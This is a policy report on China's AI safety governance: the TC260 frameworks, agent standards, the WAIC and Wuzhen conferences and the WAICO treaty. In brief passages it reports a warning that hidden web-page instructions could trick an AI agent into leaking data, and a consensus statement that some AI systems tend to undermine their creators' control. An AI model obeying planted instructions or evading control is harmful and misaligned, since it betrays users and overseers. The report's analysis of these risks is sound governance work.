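| Advice | General principles and countermeasures | Risk grading, kill switches, return to earlier versions | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a framework for agents |
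| Who acts | Developers, providers and users, in general terms | The same groups, with instructions for each stage | Companies first, with outside verification and spot checks by regulators |

The framework also shows how broad *anquan* remains. Version 3.0 lists the export controls of "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk because they can cut off chips, software and services. It criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards. It also criticises open models, which include many of China's best-known models, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy.

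### What legal force the framework has

None of the three versions of the framework is a law. DataGuidance's *China* notes that the first was a general risk assessment with guidance for different groups, not a national standard. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

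Geopolitechs suggests that the CAC likes this arrangement because the regulator was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and the yearly framework let it keep its influence through TC260. Guidance is easier to revise than binding rules when the technology changes, but it is also easier for companies to disregard until TC260 turns the relevant part into a standard and a regulator starts asking for it.

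That second stage has been slower. In January 2025 TC260 published the AI Safety Standards System, a plan for the standards that would put the first framework into practice. When WG9 began work in spring 2026, version 2.0 of the framework had been out for half a year, but TC260 had not updated the plan to match. WG9's mandate includes preparing a structured system of standards. If TC260 keeps revising the framework every September, WG9 will have to draft standards while the framework's list of risks changes.

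### Emergency response and agents

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 released a practice guide on AI emergency response. Organisations can use it to classify AI security incidents, grade them by seriousness and respond. AI Safety in China calls it a foundation for AI emergency response but notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. It would help an operator more with a data leak than with a model that had escaped from a test environment. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), thinks neither the Chinese nor the American government appears ready for a loss-of-control incident.

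Work on the agent standard has begun more publicly because OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly in China in early 2026. On 5 February, an MIIT vulnerability database published a warning about security risks in some versions. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title was viewed more than a million times on one social network. TC260 responded with a draft practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal.

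After addressing one product, TC260 published a 90-page report that spring on agents in general. It divided an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identified 11 threats with measures against each. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the committee also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would matter for loss of control too.

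The report proposes eight standards and prioritizes six for the next one to two years. They include standards for testing agents, connecting them securely and managing several agents that work together. A basic security framework for agents is first on the list, and AI Safety in China expects it to be the earliest to appear. Work on a national standard of this kind had begun before the report.

In May, before TC260 had finished a national standard for agents, the CAC and two other agencies issued joint opinions asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. The agencies also said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A future standard could turn these general demands into tests that a company can pass or fail. Until then, developers have the opinions, the practice guide and the appendix to version 3.0, but no national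 standard for agents to certify against. Under TC260's timetable, the priority standards should be ready in 2027 or 2028.

### The route abroad

Chinese standards can gain influence abroad through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together. Each country has one national body as its member, and China's is the Standardization Administration. A national body proposes a new standard, and the project goes ahead if enough other members vote for it and send experts. The members then comment on drafts and vote on the final text. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but governments often copy them into national rules, and buyers write them into contracts.

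China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, as a recommended national standard. There is no public evidence so far that any of WG9's 16 proposals has become an ISO/IEC project. The group is less than a year old and has not finished its first national standards, so it is too early to call this a failure.

Some Chinese standards would be more useful abroad than others. Few foreign governments would want a test for content that violates socialist core values, but a standard on what permissions an agent should have, or how to grade an AI incident, addresses problems that every country shares. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI makes a similar point about version 3.0, which covers agents, cyber threats and self-improving AI. He sees more common ground between the Chinese government and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, than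 people might assume. But countries that agree on the risks can still disagree about who should write the rules. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards.

Mutual recognition of test results is a more ambitious goal. A regulator in one country accepts a test from an approved laboratory in another, so the developer does not have to repeat it. Both countries have to agree on what to measure and how, and trust each other's laboratories. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou Bowen proposed exploring ways to achieve mutual recognition of AI evaluations. Participants raised a similar idea at CnAISDA's July dialogue, but neither meeting produced an agreement.

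Trust will probably be harder to establish than a common method. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses British testing software, but a foreign regulator would also want to see results for named models, which CAICT has mostly withheld. As a small first step, two laboratories could run the same test on the same open model and compare results. Neither would need access to the other country's unreleased systems.

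TC260 has changed which international venues it emphasises. Version 2.0 emphasised the United Nations, the G20, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Version 3.0, in its principle on cooperation, names WAICO as a platform for coordinating countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. WAICO's members could agree to use Chinese standards without winning a vote at ISO/IEC, but regulators in non-member countries, such as the United States, would not have to accept a Chinese test.

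## What do China's national AI conferences produce?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai and the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen produce declarations, research reports and business deals. They also give Chinese officials and foreign scientists a regular chance to meet. WAIC's official texts have become more specific about frontier AI. One from July 2026 includes a call for leading developers to proceed with prudence and put guardrails on their models. Nobody signed that text, and no company or government has to act on it. The treaty founding WAICO is a separate agreement.

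### From industry showcase to diplomatic meeting

WAIC began in 2018, soon after China's first national AI plan, as a showcase for the AI industry. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* traces the conference's content first to Shanghai's AI action plan for 2019–2021 and then to the global governance initiatives China has announced since 2022.

Preparations for the 2026 conference showed both purposes. In June, the head of Shanghai's economy and information technology commission told reporters to expect more than 300 new products, according to Yicai's *Over 300 AI Products to Make Their Global Debut at WAIC* (2026). Three weeks later, in *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who holds that post, described WAIC as the basis for a platform for international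 exchange and cooperation.

The conference's diplomatic side grew quickly from July 2024, when the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance and Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech. No official of his rank had attended before, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Li returned in 2025, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026, giving the keynote.

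| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most senior Chinese speaker | Li Qiang | Li Qiang | Xi Jinping |
| Ministerial meeting | More than 30 countries | More than 30 countries and international organisations | About 80 countries and international organisations |
| Outcome document | Shanghai Declaration | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chair's Statement |

Xi's attendance also let outsiders read his remarks on AI in full, because the government published his Shanghai speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, points out that his most detailed earlier remarks on AI came in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group. Outsiders saw only summaries of those remarks.

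### Exhibition, forums and ministers

The exhibition is the largest part of WAIC. In 2026 it attracted more than 1,100 companies, and China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) put the number of visitors at over 400,000. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) estimates that the conference led to 20.36 billion yuan in intended purchases, 25 per cent more than the year before, though these are not yet sales. The same account reports agreements on 32 AI projects in Shanghai with a total investment of more than 40.9 billion yuan, so the city has good commercial reasons to host the event regardless of its diplomatic results.

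Samm Sacks of New America, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, found many of the visitors looking at humanoid robots. Officials and academics gave carefully worded speeches in a building across the street, and she expects companies to read the speeches as policy guidance.

Nearly 160 expert forums took place in 2026, with hosts ranging from state laboratories to non-profits such as Concordia AI. A few forums have more official standing than the rest. In 2025 these were the main forum, backed by several ministries, and two plenary sessions, one of them organised by CnAISDA. At the main forum Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI would develop faster once it controlled its own training and could exceed what people can predict or control. The organisers gave this view one of their most prominent platforms, though his speech was not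 government policy.

The ministers meet separately. In 2024 they discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, according to Concordia AI. In 2025 the official summary focused on the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and the meeting had no immediate result. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the 2026 session, where Liu repeated the main points of Xi's speech and invited all countries to join WAICO. The ministry mentions "in-depth exchanges" but does not report what any other delegation said.

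### Who writes and endorses the documents

WAIC has published one main text a year since 2024, and it is hard to establish who wrote any of them. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, announced the Shanghai Declaration at the 2024 opening ceremony, as Concordia AI reported at the time. The 2025 Action Plan came out in the conference's name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could find no agency responsible for carrying it out. The foreign ministry has since treated the plan as Chinese policy. In July 2026, Sun said that China had been advancing its implementation.

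Jiemian published the full text of the third document as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. It lists the leaders who attended but no drafters, signatories or endorsers, and it doesn't name the chair. The introduction reports what "the Conference" noted and recognised, while the 15 numbered points use an undefined "we".

The dates suggest that the delegations had little to do with the wording of the chair's statement. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) is dated 17 July. That afternoon, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reported that the statement had already been released. The ministers and other representatives met on 18 July, too late for their discussion to shape it. Diplomats could have negotiated the text in advance, but there is no public evidence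 that they did.

The content of the Chair's Statement also suggests that its authors were Chinese. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI always under human control. The Chair's Statement lists the same measures in the same order, so Chinese officials most likely prepared the two texts together.

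A chair's statement is a summary that the host issues on its own authority, without other delegations voting on it or signing it. For a joint declaration, governments negotiate the wording and agree to be associated with the result. A joint declaration is usually not legally binding either, but other countries can remind a government of what it accepted. Delegations have little reason to fight over wording they dislike in a chair's statement, because it commits only the chair, and only politically. The Thai prime minister therefore took on no obligations under the statement by going to Shanghai.

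The foreign ministry reported that the visiting leaders "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi", but this is the host's description of their speeches and refers to Xi's proposals, not to the 15 points. The statement binds companies even less, because it is neither a law nor a promise they made. China faces some political risk because its own ministry publicised the text, but the statement contains no deadline or reporting duty that anyone could use to show China had failed.

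Chinese agencies also publish their own documents at the conference. In 2026 the NDRC released an action plan on cooperation in AI development, and the CAC released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina notes that the action plan promises scientific public goods to developing countries and that the initiative has a section on respecting different models of governance. These documents are better evidence of what a particular agency wants, because each has a known author with a budget or regulatory powers.

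### What the three texts say about safety

The table compares the main safety provisions. The 2024 and 2025 columns are based on Concordia AI's summaries, which are brief, particularly on the Shanghai Declaration. A dash means the summary does not mention the subject, though the document itself may.

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) | Chair's Statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
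| Human control | – | – | AI should always remain under human control |
| Misuse | Prevent hacking and use by terrorists | Systems for tracing misuse | Joint action against use by terrorists, extremists and organised crime |
| Leading developers | – | – | Prudent research, guardrails and safe deployment of frontier models |
| Testing | – | Risk testing, with shared platforms whose results countries would recognise | No provision on testing models |
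| Emergency response | – | Emergency response and a global framework for sharing information about threats | Crisis management and emergency response on a global scale |
| AI agents | – | – | Defined authority, limits on behaviour, tracing and risk alerts |

The line on human control had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Li Qiang made the same point at WAIC in 2025. The more interesting passage, on leading developers, begins with the danger that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It then calls on "global leading AI enterprises" to advance their research prudently, equip large language models with "necessary guardrails", deploy frontier models safely and guard against systemic risks.

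This is the closest any official Chinese text for an international audience comes to requesting something from the companies that build the most capable models, but the request is weaker than the one developers accepted in Seoul in 2024. The statement doesn't identify the leading companies or explain which guardrails are necessary. A company would not have to publish a framework, let anyone check its models or stop at any level of risk. The word "global" is also ambiguous. American officials could read the passage as criticism of their own companies, whose models had caused most of that year's alarm about hacking. But its wording applies equally to Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference.

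The 2026 Chair's Statement is less specific about testing than the earlier Action Plan. The Action Plan proposed shared platforms for safety tests and mutual recognition of the results. The Chair's Statement asks countries to recognise each other's standards, but two countries can accept the same standard and still distrust each other's laboratories. The plan also called for more research on making AI systems interpretable, and for safety guidelines and a compliance system for open-source developers. The statement says only that the joint development of open-source ecosystems should happen "in a responsible manner".

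The passage on agents is an advance, at least in subject matter. It calls for clear boundaries on what an agent may decide and do, and for ways to trace its behaviour afterwards. These measures are close to the limits on autonomy that TC260 had recommended that spring, so companies can consult the committee's work to see what the general wording means in practice.

The most concrete promises in Shanghai concerned development. Xi offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, application centres with six regional organisations, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Each of these promises includes a number that outsiders can check later, which the safety passages lack.

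### Who came and who stayed away

Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended WAIC in 2026, according to the Shanghai government. The figure does not separate countries from organisations. About 80 of them joined the High-Level Meeting, the conference's main diplomatic session. The city also counted 1,568 experts, including 432 speakers from abroad and 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal.

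Three foreign heads of state or government spoke at the opening: the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had sent a video message in 2025, according to SpaceDaily, also spoke, and his presence was a gain for the hosts. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who attended the conference and saw Xi's speech as a signal that developing countries can rely on China.

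The Chinese accounts name no Western head of state or government. They don't list delegations below that level, so it is unclear whether Washington sent officials to the High-Level Meeting. British, American and Dutch delegates were in Shanghai that week and attended CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, notes that China and the United States were then preparing their first government talks on AI under President Trump, which gave both sides another place to meet.

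Western governments had taken part in the past. In 2025 the speakers included Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to News Sniffer's archived news report *China calls for global AI cooperation*. Elon Musk, a regular at earlier opening ceremonies in person or by video, did not speak that year.

### What the safety forums concluded

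Concordia AI counted 10 forums on AI safety and governance among the 133 at WAIC in 2023, 15 among the 107 in 2024, and 16 in 2025. It hosts one of these forums every year, so it knows the subject well but also has an interest in the topic's prominence.

Its 2024 forum included speakers who seldom appear together, such as Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI research institute, and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mainly American developers. One panel agreed that current methods of training models to behave well cannot ensure that they are safe. Another recognised that safety testing was insufficient and ad hoc. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, wanted 10 per cent of AI research and development spending to go to safety, while the law professor Ji Weidong supported a third.

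They also discussed how China and the United States might cooperate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommended "safety in parallel" over "safety by agreement". Technical and policy experts from the two countries would first compare good practice, and each country could improve its own safety work without waiting for a deal between leaders. An agreement might follow later. By this standard, a forum can be useful without producing a joint text if participants use what they learned there.

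The strongest statement on loss of control to come out of a WAIC week was unofficial. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai just before the July 2025 conference, and participants signed the "Shanghai Consensus". The Consensus states that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. It asks frontier developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, and calls for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Unlike the Chair's Statement, the Consensus has named signatories, but they signed as individuals and cannot commit a government.

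WAIC also gives such scientists access to officials. In 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining before the conference and a vice-minister of science and technology during it. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, the focus of his public speeches, but the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed. That week Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups also ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it, so it is hard to know what the workshop achieved.

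By 2026 attention had moved to agents. Sacks heard speakers in the smaller forums debate whether agents should have legal status and liability, and whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number from the factory until the end of its life. At Concordia AI's forum on 19 July, more than 20 experts discussed risk monitoring, agents that escape control, and how to manage frontier risk internationally, according to the state broadcaster's report *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (王 and 高, 2026).

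*AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), in the state economic newspaper 经济参考报, reports more of what speakers said at the conference. Bengio warned that safeguards may still be improving more slowly than AI's abilities. Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, argued that people used to look for a single flaw and patch it, but an agent combines a model with data, tools, permissions and business processes, and a fault in any of them can spread to the others. Experts at the conference concluded that testing an agent once before launch is no longer enough and that operators need to check it for as long as it runs.

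Concordia AI and its partners released five pieces of work there. The new version of its risk monitoring platform covers more than 80 models from 16 companies and adds harmful manipulation to the earlier risk categories. A database collects over 200 tests of frontier risks. They also published a draft report on emergency response for public comment. The draft addresses a gap in the Chair's Statement, which had called for emergency response two days earlier without describing how it would work. However, Concordia AI and its partners have no power to put the draft into effect.

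Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, told Sixth Tone that many experts at the 2026 forums feared that threats and misuse were developing faster than society's defences. He had also noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Paul Triolo, whose account appears in the report by Graylin and colleagues, also found that thinking about safety had changed greatly since the 2025 conference. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

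Alvin Graylin came away from the same conference less encouraged. His contacts told him that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules and give little priority to loss of control. The contacts are unnamed, but their description fits the lack of published safety frameworks from Chinese developers. The two impressions are compatible because Triolo was describing mainly research institutes, while Graylin was describing companies, whose release decisions aren't made by the scientists who speak at safety forums.

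Graylin heard one detailed proposal for cooperation, at a session on artificial general intelligence (in China, usually AI able to do human work). The speakers suggested that countries with different laws could still agree on how to communicate. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies adopted common signals and rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries. For AI, governments would agree on a way to classify incidents, a format for reporting them and a threshold for urgency. Several people also told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither idea appears in the Chair's Statement.

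### The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen

The World Internet Conference, which the CAC sponsors, takes place in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. It covers the internet as a whole and took up AI safety later than WAIC did. Its only AI forum in 2023 was not about safety or governance, but two of its four AI forums in 2024 were. It also set up an expert committee on AI in 2024, which Zeng Yi said at the time would work on safety and governance.

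In November 2025 the World Internet Conference proposed a framework for managing frontier AI risk with the United Nations at its centre. The framework extends the UN-led approach of the Global AI Governance Initiative to the most capable models. The committee appears to have held a seminar in Beijing on 15 July 2026, two days before WAIC opened, on how countries and organisations could manage these risks together. The details come from an AI-generated article on the financial site 金融界, *前沿AI安全风险协同治理”研讨会在京召开提三点建议* (2026), which is weak evidence. It reports that the UN's envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, sent a video address and that the participants recommended better identification and monitoring of risks.

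The 2026 Wuzhen Summit, held from 2 to 5 November, gave more attention to open AI models than to limits on dangerous ones. In his keynote, Li Qiang promised respect for other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns and opposed a "digital iron curtain", as Tao and Yin (2026) report in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*. About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions attended, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Officials from nearly 20 countries attended the ministerial meeting, far fewer countries than at WAIC's High-Level Meeting in July.

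The main new document was the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. It contains 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit. Like the WAIC texts, it is an appeal. Science and Technology Daily names no government or company that has agreed to carry it out.

The developers' remarks in Wuzhen were more informative. 光明网's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026), from a state news site, reports a discussion between people who work on China's leading open models. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, argued that closed models are risky too, but accepted that releasing a model openly may magnify the danger. He said colleagues were addressing this by analysing the models and restricting some abilities of those they release.

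Even this short description is useful because DeepSeek has disclosed so little about its safety work. In the reported remarks, Gao did not specify which abilities the company restricts or how it decides. DeepSeek does not seem to have restricted hacking much in the models already available, since its V4.1-Flash had scored highly on Moonshot's hacking test a few weeks earlier.

Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, agreed with Gao. He said that developers cannot repair every copy of an open model and that users can get round its safeguards, weaknesses TC260 had also listed in September. He acknowledged them publicly even though Alibaba is one of the companies most committed to open models and the conference's theme was openness.

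Foreign participants saw a possible role for Wuzhen in technical standards. Arnaud Taddei hoped that the summit would do more to coordinate these standards, according to *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026). He chairs the security study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecoms standards. Hu Naying of CAICT described a more modest role for Wuzhen, which would bring governments, companies and researchers together to build support for technical rules written by bodies such as the ITU.

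## How will the World AI Cooperation Organization work?

WAICO will be a forum of governments, run by a Council of its member states and a Secretariat. Its members have agreed to match buyers of AI with suppliers, train people and bring their technical standards closer together. They have given it no stated power to test models or inspect the companies that build them. By early December 2026, 38 states had signed the founding agreement. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, and only China and Russia were publicly known to have approved it by then.

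### From proposal to signing in under a year

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. SB News' *Development under control*, from a Belarusian state publisher, reports that Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at that year's World AI Conference. Xi Jinping raised the subject at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. The next public step came on 17 June 2026, when officials presenting a white paper on global governance said they were speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

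Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before the 2026 conference opened. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists 29 signatories, including China, and records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers. Others sent officials responsible for the economy or technology, such as Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs and Kazakhstan's minister for AI.

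Eight more states signed at the end of July, bringing the number of signatories to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July, then Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to 38 founding members in Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), but did not name the 38th.

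The signatories include more than China's political allies. Russia, Belarus and Iran signed, but so did the large democracies of Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, and Serbia and Georgia, which are candidates to join the European Union. Most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had signed by 16 July, and Brunei and Vietnam signed later.

Negotiators finished the agreement within a year of Li's proposal, which is fast for a treaty among 29 states. That speed may be why they left much for the Council to settle later, including its chair's powers and the size of each member's contribution.

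### Is the treaty in force?

The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization has probably not entered into force yet. Under Article 15, it needs only three ratifications to do so, according to a commentary on the agreement's main articles by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece.

China was the first country to approve the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, did so on 6 November 2026. Its one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily printed in full, contains no reservations or conditions.

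Russia came second, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement. The government published it on 18 November, as Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports. The government accepted the treaty without sending it through parliament for ratification. Acceptance and ratification usually have the same effect in international law, so Russia's decision should count towards the three. An acceptance normally counts from when the state formally communicates it, and the decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

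By early December, there was no public sign that a third signatory had approved the treaty, and no announcement that it had taken effect. A smaller signatory could have approved it with little publicity, so its status could change quickly.

WAICO's "founding members" are not legally members until the agreement is in force. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, already referred to 29 "member states" on the day after the ceremony. Those states had signed the agreement, but most still have to approve it before they owe WAICO money or can vote in its Council. Guo said in November that China was still working to get the organisation running.

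### What the members agreed to do

Article 2 sets out four purposes. Members want AI that puts people first and is available to everyone. They also want more international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, and wider access to AI technology and services. The last is to address AI's risks together while promoting AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy".

Two of those four adjectives, "safe" and "secure", may both come from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either. Magliveras's English has both adjectives, but Sputnik's Chinese summary of the purposes uses 安全 once, followed by "ethical" and "trustworthy", and RCC's English summary has only "safe". A government concerned about accidents and one concerned about political threats could therefore both read the clause as covering their concern.

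Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists what it will do:

- build a platform to match supply with demand among members
- help members build up their own AI capacity
- align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice
- strengthen scientific cooperation and encourage a joint open-source ecosystem
- promote global governance of AI, and convergence with the process at the United Nations
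- cooperate with other international organisations

Most of the organization's purposes and functions concern obtaining and using AI. The fourth purpose mentions safety, but none of the functions is specifically about it. The limit to civilian AI also excludes military AI, one of the hardest subjects in AI diplomacy. The two will be difficult to separate in practice, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid, and the developers who release such models are mostly private companies.

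### Who decides

Under Article 5, WAICO has two organs, the Council and the Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions and may set up subsidiary bodies. Under Article 6, it elects a chairperson at its yearly plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found no further detail about what the chairperson may do, and he expects the Council to settle this in its rules of procedure.

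Under Article 7, a plenary session can make decisions only if two-thirds of all members are present. The members present first seek consensus, which in diplomacy means that nobody formally objects. If every effort to reach consensus fails, they vote, and a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

The table shows this calculation for the 38 current signatories, the original 29, and the minimum of three, assuming that every member present votes for or against.

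| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With 38 members, then, 18 states could decide for all of them at a thinly attended session, which is slightly less than half.

Abstentions can further lower the number of votes needed. In the UN General Assembly and many other bodies, a state that abstains counts as present but not as voting. If WAICO adopts the same practice and five states abstain at a session with the minimum attendance of 26, 14 of the remaining 21 votes are enough. The Council could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour, if the agreement allows it.

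For the two smaller cases, Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three. Neither reaches two-thirds if every state present votes, because 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent and one out of two is half. Both are correct if one state abstains, because 13 out of 19 is just over two-thirds and the single vote is the only one cast.

The rule also protects minorities. If all 38 members attend and vote, 13 of them can defeat a proposal. The same 13 could also prevent a vote by staying away, because the remaining 25 would be one short of a quorum. Magliveras mentions no veto for China and no extra votes for members that pay more, so on paper a group of African or Southeast Asian states could block a proposal that China wanted.

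The Council may at first have only three members. If one more state ratifies well before the others, the Council will consist of China, Russia and that state, and any two of them could hold a valid session. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then become a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation. The Council could also adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the first scale of contributions before the other 35 signatories had a vote.

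China has good reason to avoid letting two or three governments organise the body among themselves, since it would then hardly look like a world organisation. China could wait for more ratifications before calling the first session. But signatories that care about the rules have an incentive to ratify early.

### Money, membership and withdrawal

Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale that the Council sets. Article 9 bases the scale on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and the Council may also consider how developed a country is and how much it can afford. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed members. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. One possible reason is that the classes already exist, so governments did not need to negotiate a scale from scratch.

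The agreement also allows contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves them and they do not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes. WAICO can keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services, including to non-member states.

Company money creates a conflict of interest, because a developer could help pay for the organisation in which governments align the rules and standards for its products. The Council's approval is some protection, but the protection would be stronger if the Council also published the names of donors and the amounts. The financial regulations, which the Council has yet to adopt, would be the natural place to require this.

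The Council has not set any contributions. If China pays most of the budget, other members will find it harder to use their equal votes against China. The host of a new organisation often pays more at the start, so a large Chinese share after ten years would be stronger evidence of Chinese influence than a large share in the first years.

Article 10 opens membership to every state and lists no criteria, but the Council has to approve each application. Magliveras doubts that the European Union's members will ever be interested in joining, if only because they already have binding rules in the AI Act. This explanation is weak, since China has binding AI rules too and still founded WAICO. Distrust of an organisation that China designed is a more likely obstacle.

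A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still has to pay what it owes. Such an easy exit limits what a majority can impose on other members. If the Council adopted a standard that some members thought would harm their companies, those members could leave in about a year.

### What WAICO could do about safety

The agreement gives WAICO a reason to work on safety but few tools for doing so. The table's middle column relies on Magliveras's account of the articles.

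| Possible task | Basis in the agreement | What WAICO would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods for testing models | Sharing good practice (Article 3) | Technical staff |
| Agree on a common safety standard | Aligning rules and standards (Article 3) | Members willing to apply it at home |
| Warn members about dangerous incidents | Addressing risks together (Article 2) | A duty to report incidents |
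| Test models itself | No stated power | Engineers, computers and access to models |
| Inspect developers | No stated power | A right of entry and the consent of the host country |

The first three tasks need no new treaty. The Council could set up a subsidiary body on safety, ask members to send specialists, and publish a shared method for testing agents or reporting incidents. TC260 has already named WAICO as a place to coordinate technical standards. WAICO might even be able to test open models, because anyone can download them. It might charge for this work under its rule on revenue.

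Magliveras describes no article in the WAICO agreement that requires members to accept inspectors, makes companies hand over information about their models, or sets out what happens when a company refuses. WAICO would need all three to have an inspection system like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which some participants at the Shanghai conference cited as a model for AI. The agency can send inspectors to nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in. Those states also have to declare their nuclear material, which inspectors can then check.

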